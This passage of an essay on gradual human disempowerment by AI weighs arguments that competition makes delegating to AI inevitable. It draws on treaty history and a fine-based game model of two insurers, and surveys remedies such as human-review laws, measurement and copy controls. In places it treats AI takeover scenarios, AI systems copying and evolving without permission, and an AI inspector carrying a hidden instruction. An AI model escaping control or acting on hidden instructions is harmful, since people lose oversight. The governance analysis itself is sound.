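*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) makes the boldest claim, that full automation is inevitable. It compares humanity to a stream flowing into a valley, whose arrival barriers can only delay. All three writers work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Their claim is about automation, not about people losing control, though Barnett thinks humanity could lose power peacefully. A forum post, *Human agency at stake*, accepts that automation is inevitable but denies that this is what limits people's power to act.

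Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to keep pushing people out of decisions unless rivals coordinate. They think people can still intervene, though "no one has a concrete plausible plan". Andrew Critch is more pessimistic about what people will do. In 2024 he gave an additional 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control of the Earth to AI and die out as a result. Davidson thinks disempowerment of that kind is much less likely.

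These claims call for different policies. If full automation is inevitable, a government should concentrate on who will own the machines, but if the outcome depends on coordination, it should also negotiate with its rivals.

### Competition and the open door

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, gives the best account of why people's choices might have little effect on the outcome. In a February 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that military and economic competition "forces us through", in reply to an old argument that technology merely opens a door and forces nobody to do anything. A group can ignore a useful technology until another group uses it to get ahead. The first group must then adopt the technology or lose resources to those who have.

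His main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. They gathered the country's gunmakers in one place, paid them not to make guns, and kept the samurai at the top of society for more than two centuries. In 1853 Commodore Perry arrived with American steamships, demonstrated his cannon and demanded trade. Within 15 years Japan had gone through a revolution, and its new rulers set out to learn everything they could from the West.

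Dafoe's claim that the Japanese forgot how to make firearms is an exaggeration, since villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals off their crops. But Japan did fall far behind in weapons, and it could stay behind for so long partly because islands are hard to invade. An insurer has no such protection from competitors, since its customers can leave within a year.

Competition can also change behaviour before anyone loses. Engineers test wings in wind tunnels to find bad designs without crashing a plane. Managers and generals similarly anticipate defeat and try to avoid it, so firms may delegate to AI even while few of their rivals are failing.

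Companies may also imagine a threat that isn't there. An insurer that believes delegation to AI is inevitable may dismiss its human reviewers early, and its rivals may then treat the dismissals as evidence that it is. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* criticises such predictions, which earn forecasters lecture fees and comfort the public by making the future seem already decided. The article argues that household refrigerators run on electricity instead of gas because the power industry influenced what people bought, not because electricity was bound to win.

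Competition may shape states as well as the machines they buy. Kulveit and colleagues draw on *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), in which Morgan MacInnes, Ben Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that a seemingly beneficial technology can make people worse off by giving an advantage to states that treat their people unequally. Under competition, they write, "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people".

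Two centuries of data support part of this argument. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad found that states adopted new technology faster when power was less concentrated among them, apparently because leaders feared attack or coercion. The pressure is therefore real, but it should be weaker when two states hold most of the power than when ten states are equally powerful.

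Dafoe doesn't think that competition settles everything. He compares historians' dispute to one about water, in which some people study the ripples made by wind and stones while others notice that the Moon moves the tides. Two observers of the insurance industry could likewise both be right. One who sat in on Alder's board meetings would see managers arguing and changing their minds, while one who compared a thousand insurers over thirty years might see nearly all of them drift the same way.

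### Inventions that arrive when they are ready

Barnett and colleagues cite a different kind of evidence. People who have never met often invent the same thing. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each discovered the modern way of smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. When the Spanish reached Mexico, they found that the Aztecs also had street grids, tax officials and professional soldiers. Barnett and colleagues also estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 became available only around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 two years later.

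AI that replaces workers will probably outcompete AI that assists them, because someone with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room to use it, whereas a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

People have held back some technologies, including nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues argue in response that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal and gas also generate electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several states built them despite efforts to stop their spread. Cloning people would take decades to give a country any advantage, so one generation of restraint proves little. They say attempts to prevent a technology fail when it offers a quick and overwhelming advantage. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The American government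 tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s and gave up within five years.

This is good evidence that inventions are hard to suppress, but gradual disempowerment depends on how people use AI once it exists. Nuclear weapons support the argument less on that point, since only nine states have them and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that people may be able to delay or regulate a technology even if they can't forgo it.

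Their point about substitutes can also support restraint. If checking an AI system's decisions takes little time or money, a system that people check is a close substitute for one that nobody checks. An insurer that had to spend 2% of its premiums on human review would give up far less than one that couldn't use AI at all. A checked system is a much worse substitute in share trading or missile defence, where a person may take longer to read the recommendation than the system has to act on it.

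Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State Is Inevitable*, argued that as war became more destructive, military rivalry between states would lead them to form a single world state. If he was right, the competition that seems to make delegation to AI unavoidable would eventually end.

### When rivals held back

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) describes a surprising number of promising technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, though many people at the time thought them inevitable. Maas, who wrote it, has collected about 160 candidate cases, many of which need more research. A case counts as restraint only if the technology would have been worth pursuing. Early electric cars lost to petrol cars partly because their batteries were poor, so their decline did not require restraint.

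British cotton mills are a better test, because mill owners clearly gained from hiring young children. In 1819 Parliament banned cotton mills from employing children under nine, but it provided no effective inspection. An owner who obeyed the law paid more for labour than a rival who ignored it. In 1833 Parliament extended the ban to most other textile mills and appointed inspectors, though only four for the whole country. Mills then employed fewer young children, partly because of the law and partly because better machinery had reduced the need for them.

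Governments have sometimes restrained one another too. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they agreed to cut production of CFCs, the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out. In 2018 scientists found from air samples that someone was making one of the banned chemicals again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

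Other agreements failed. Five naval powers agreed in 1922 to limit their battleships, but Japan resented its smaller quota and left the agreement in 1936. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing it.

| Practice | Who had to comply | Could others see a breach? | Gain from cheating | Agreement about the harm | Result |
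|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making CFCs | A few large producers | Yes, in air samples | Small once substitutes existed | Wide | Largely held |
| Building battleships | Five navies | Yes, in shipyards | Large | Weak | Held for about 14 years |
| Making biological weapons | Any state with laboratories | Rarely | Uncertain | Wide | Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale |
| Using strong encryption | Anyone with a computer | Rarely | Large | Weak | Restrictions collapsed |

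Restraint seems to last longest when few parties have to comply, others can see a breach, cheating brings little advantage and the parties agree about the harm. These cases are too few to establish a rule, and the example of the cotton mills suggests that inspectors can make up for a large number of parties.

AI meets these conditions only in part. Few companies can train the most capable models, and the data centres they need are large enough to see from space. But millions of firms can delegate work to a finished model, and an outsider can't easily tell whether a manager reads what she approves. The gain from delegating could also be large. People disagree about the harm, too. Barnett and colleagues want to speed up full automation because they expect it to bring medical cures and vast wealth.

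### A penalty for the two insurers

In the game between Alder and Birch, delegating gained an insurer $4 million if its rival kept human review and $3 million if its rival delegated too. Suppose a regulator now fines any insurer that delegates *F* million dollars. Keeping review is the better choice against a rival that keeps it if

10 > 14 − *F*

and against a rival that delegates if

4 > 7 − *F*

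The first inequality requires a fine above $4 million, and the second requires one above $3 million. If a fine of more than $4 million is certain to be imposed, each insurer therefore does better by keeping review, whatever its rival does. Both keep their reviewers and earn $10 million, and neither pays the fine.

With a slightly smaller fine of $3.5 million, an insurer would earn more by delegating if its rival kept its reviewers ($10.5 million against $10 million), but less if the rival had already delegated ($3.5 million against $4 million). One insurer would probably delegate and pay the fine, while the other kept its reviewers and earned only $4 million.

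The regulator won't catch every breach. If it catches a fraction *q* of them, the average cost of delegating is *q* × *F*, so the fine *F* must exceed $4 million/*q*. That is $8 million if the regulator catches half of all breaches, and $40 million, or four years of an insurer's normal profit, if it catches one in ten. An insurer that couldn't pay that much might ignore the threat and risk bankruptcy, so better inspection can deter insurers that a heavier fine wouldn't.

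Two patient insurers might keep their reviewers without a regulator. Suppose each keeps its reviewers until the other delegates, and then delegates for good. The firm that delegates first gains $4 million in the first year but loses $3 million in every later year, because both firms then earn $7 million instead of $10 million. If a dollar next year is worth *d* dollars today, the later losses total 3*d*/(1 − *d*) million dollars. They exceed the gain if *d* is above 4/7, or about 0.57, so even a fairly impatient firm would keep its reviewers.

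This threat would fail if the cheat drove its rival out of business in the first year. It also works badly among fifty insurers, who may not know which of them cheated and can't punish one without hurting the rest. Competition law might also forbid such an agreement.

### Why states are harder to restrain

No regulator can fine a powerful state the way it can fine an insurer. Other states can restrict trade with a country that breaks an agreement, but they lose trade too, so each would rather leave the punishment to others. A state that expected to gain a decisive lead might not fear punishment.

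Breaches are also harder to see. Satellites could count missile silos during the Cold War, but they can't show whether a general thought about an AI system's advice before following it. The stakes are also higher. When an insurer fails, its staff can look for other jobs, but a state that loses a war may cease to exist, and its leaders might accept almost any penalty to avoid that.

Speed makes the problem worse because automated systems can act before people have time to intervene. In 2010, trading programs reacting to one another caused a sudden crash in American share prices before safeguards halted trading. Dafoe mentions a similar worry about war, in which automated forces might escalate a clash before people could stop them. Unlike stock trades, which an exchange can cancel afterwards, a missile strike can't be undone. A government that insisted on human decisions might therefore fear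 losing before its commanders could decide how to respond.

Kulveit and colleagues add that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the countries whose people have the least influence may end up with the most powerful economies. A restriction that only one country adopts could then make matters worse everywhere else.

States have agreed to one narrow limit on AI. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Conditions favored agreement because few states have such weapons, the harm is obvious, and neither leader had much to gain by letting a machine decide. But the statement included no way to check compliance, and it didn't cover the earlier decisions that might bring a crisis to the point of nuclear use.

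Competition also affects the people who are supposed to control it. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study of 272 experts, in which participants give ratings and can revise them after reading one another's comments. One participant thought those who govern AI were highly vulnerable to competition because it shapes the policies they pursue. Another expected firms to release products they knew were likely to do great harm, as car and chemical companies had done. These are individual opinions, but they help to explain why a government might weaken its own rules.

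### What each remedy would interrupt

If human influence were measured, people would be less likely to lose it without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues suggest reporting AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital. They would also track how much money AI systems spend unsupervised, how many major company decisions they make, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to follow. Measurement imposes no penalties itself, but it could make smaller ones sufficient. A regulator that caught every breach instead of half could achieve the same deterrence with half the fine. The figures might mislead, however, because a decision that a person signed without reading could count as a human one.

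Requiring humans to make decisions would directly block delegation to AI, and some laws already do this. European data protection law lets people ask for human review of many important decisions that a company has made entirely by machine. Since January 2025, California has required a doctor or another qualified professional to make the decision when a health insurer refuses treatment as medically unnecessary, though the insurer may also use AI.

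A signature may not show that someone has properly reviewed a decision, however. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American insurer Cigna had used an automated system to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more value people give up by following a rule, the greater their incentive to get around it, so they regard limits on AI mostly as stopgaps. A rule that set a minimum review time for each refusal would be harder to evade than one that required only a signature.

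The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, also requires developers to design high-risk systems, including those that set prices for life and health insurance, so that people can oversee and overrule them. Most of the rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, partly because the technical standards weren't ready and partly to reduce the burden on business, which is the kind of pressure Kulveit and colleagues describe.

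Spreading ownership would not remove the pressure to delegate to AI, since an insurer's new shareholders would profit from delegation too. It would give people an income and some bargaining power after their wages had gone. Congress created a small version in 2025, when it voted to put $1,000 into an investment account for each eligible American child born from 2025 to 2028. At 7% a year, that would grow to about $3,400 by the child's eighteenth birthday, which is far too little to live on. *The Windfall Clause* (2020) proposed that AI companies promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. A company has the least to lose from such a promise while nobody knows which company will earn those profits.

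Idaho and Utah have taken a different precaution by denying AI systems legal personhood, which makes it harder for those systems to acquire wealth of their own. A company can still let an AI system manage its money, so these laws protect people's ownership of wealth more than their control over it.

Controlling the copying of AI systems would limit their ability to spread and evolve without permission. Such controls may be hard to enforce, because people managed to smuggle machinery in the past, and a model's weights are much easier to carry than a loom. But running a million copies takes many chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide. Rana and Singh's proposal to measure a system's capacity to evolve would help regulators decide which systems to watch. California's 2025 law on the most advanced models requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents,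 but it doesn't limit how many copies they run. None of these measures would stop Alder from delegating every claim to a licensed system.

AI might also help people coordinate. Dafoe imagines two parties each sending an AI delegate into a sealed "box" that releases only a proposed deal or the news that there is none. Negotiators often hide what they would accept because they fear the other side will exploit it, but the delegates could discuss it freely. Google DeepMind has also tested a system called the Habermas Machine, which reads a group's opinions on a political question and drafts a statement that all its members might accept. According to Dafoe, it did this better than people hired for the same task.

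Alder and Birch already know that they would both be better off keeping their reviewers, but they need a way to check that each firm complies with an agreement to do so. A sealed AI inspector could perhaps read each firm's private records and report only whether the firm had kept its promise. Both firms would have to trust the inspector, though, and somebody could have hidden an instruction in it that changed its behaviour in certain cases. Dafoe also doubts that very capable AI systems will automatically be good at cooperating, since their goals may be stranger than people's and harder for others to read.

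He compares early work on such tools to inventing the seatbelt before the car. Companies will develop some of them anyway because customers want them, so public money does the most good when it funds tools the market would supply too late. It is hard to know in advance which tools those are.

### A power strong enough to end competition

If competition causes the problem, one solution is an authority that can stop it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined digital minds that enjoyed art, humour and friendship losing out to minds that only worked, until perhaps no conscious minds remained. Taxes and subsidies could protect the minds that lived well, but only if their rivals could not escape these policies. He concluded that controlling this kind of evolution would require a "singleton", a single world authority that could prevent any threat to its supremacy. It might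 be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine.

Such an authority would itself be dangerous. Citizens of a badly governed country can sometimes emigrate, and other countries can show them that a better life is possible. Under a singleton, there would be no other country to move to or compare with their own. If the authority used AI for its police and administration, it wouldn't need people's cooperation either, so they might avoid subordination to competing machines but become subordinate to a single ruler.

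The Montreal Protocol suggests a less dangerous approach. It restricted a few chemicals without a world government, and the countries that signed it still competed over everything else. Gradual disempowerment involves far more practices, and separate treaties could hardly cover them all. But people could correct many mistakes made in other areas if they kept honest elections, command of armies and police, and the ability to replace the AI systems that run essential services, so they may not need to protect every decision. Competitive pressure would still be strongest on some of these safeguards, especially command of armies.

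### How much time there might be

In 2024, Critch put 40 of his forecast's 50 percentage points of risk between 2030 and 2040. He expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050. He was forecasting extinction, but people could lose much of their influence sooner, or without dying out.

Erdil, one of the three writers who call full automation inevitable, thinks AI is unlikely to surpass every human expert before 2029. These views are consistent because an inevitable outcome can still be decades away. Epoch AI also looked decades ahead in its guesses about falling wages.

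Some of the disagreement comes from how the question is worded. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers led by Katja Grace, the combined forecast gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. AI has advanced so quickly since the survey that neither date is a good guide now, but the 69-year gap shows how much wording can affect a forecast.

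Past restraints on industry took a long time to arrange. Chemists warned about CFCs in 1974, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol 13 years later. Parliament passed its first law on children in cotton mills in 1802 but didn't appoint inspectors until 1833. Governments have less time than either effort took if Critch is right, though they may have long enough to see which rules work if Erdil is.

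A government can act without knowing which forecast is correct. It could pay insurers and hospitals to keep some staff who can work without AI. This would waste a little money if powerful AI arrived late, but if it arrived early, there would be no time to train such staff.
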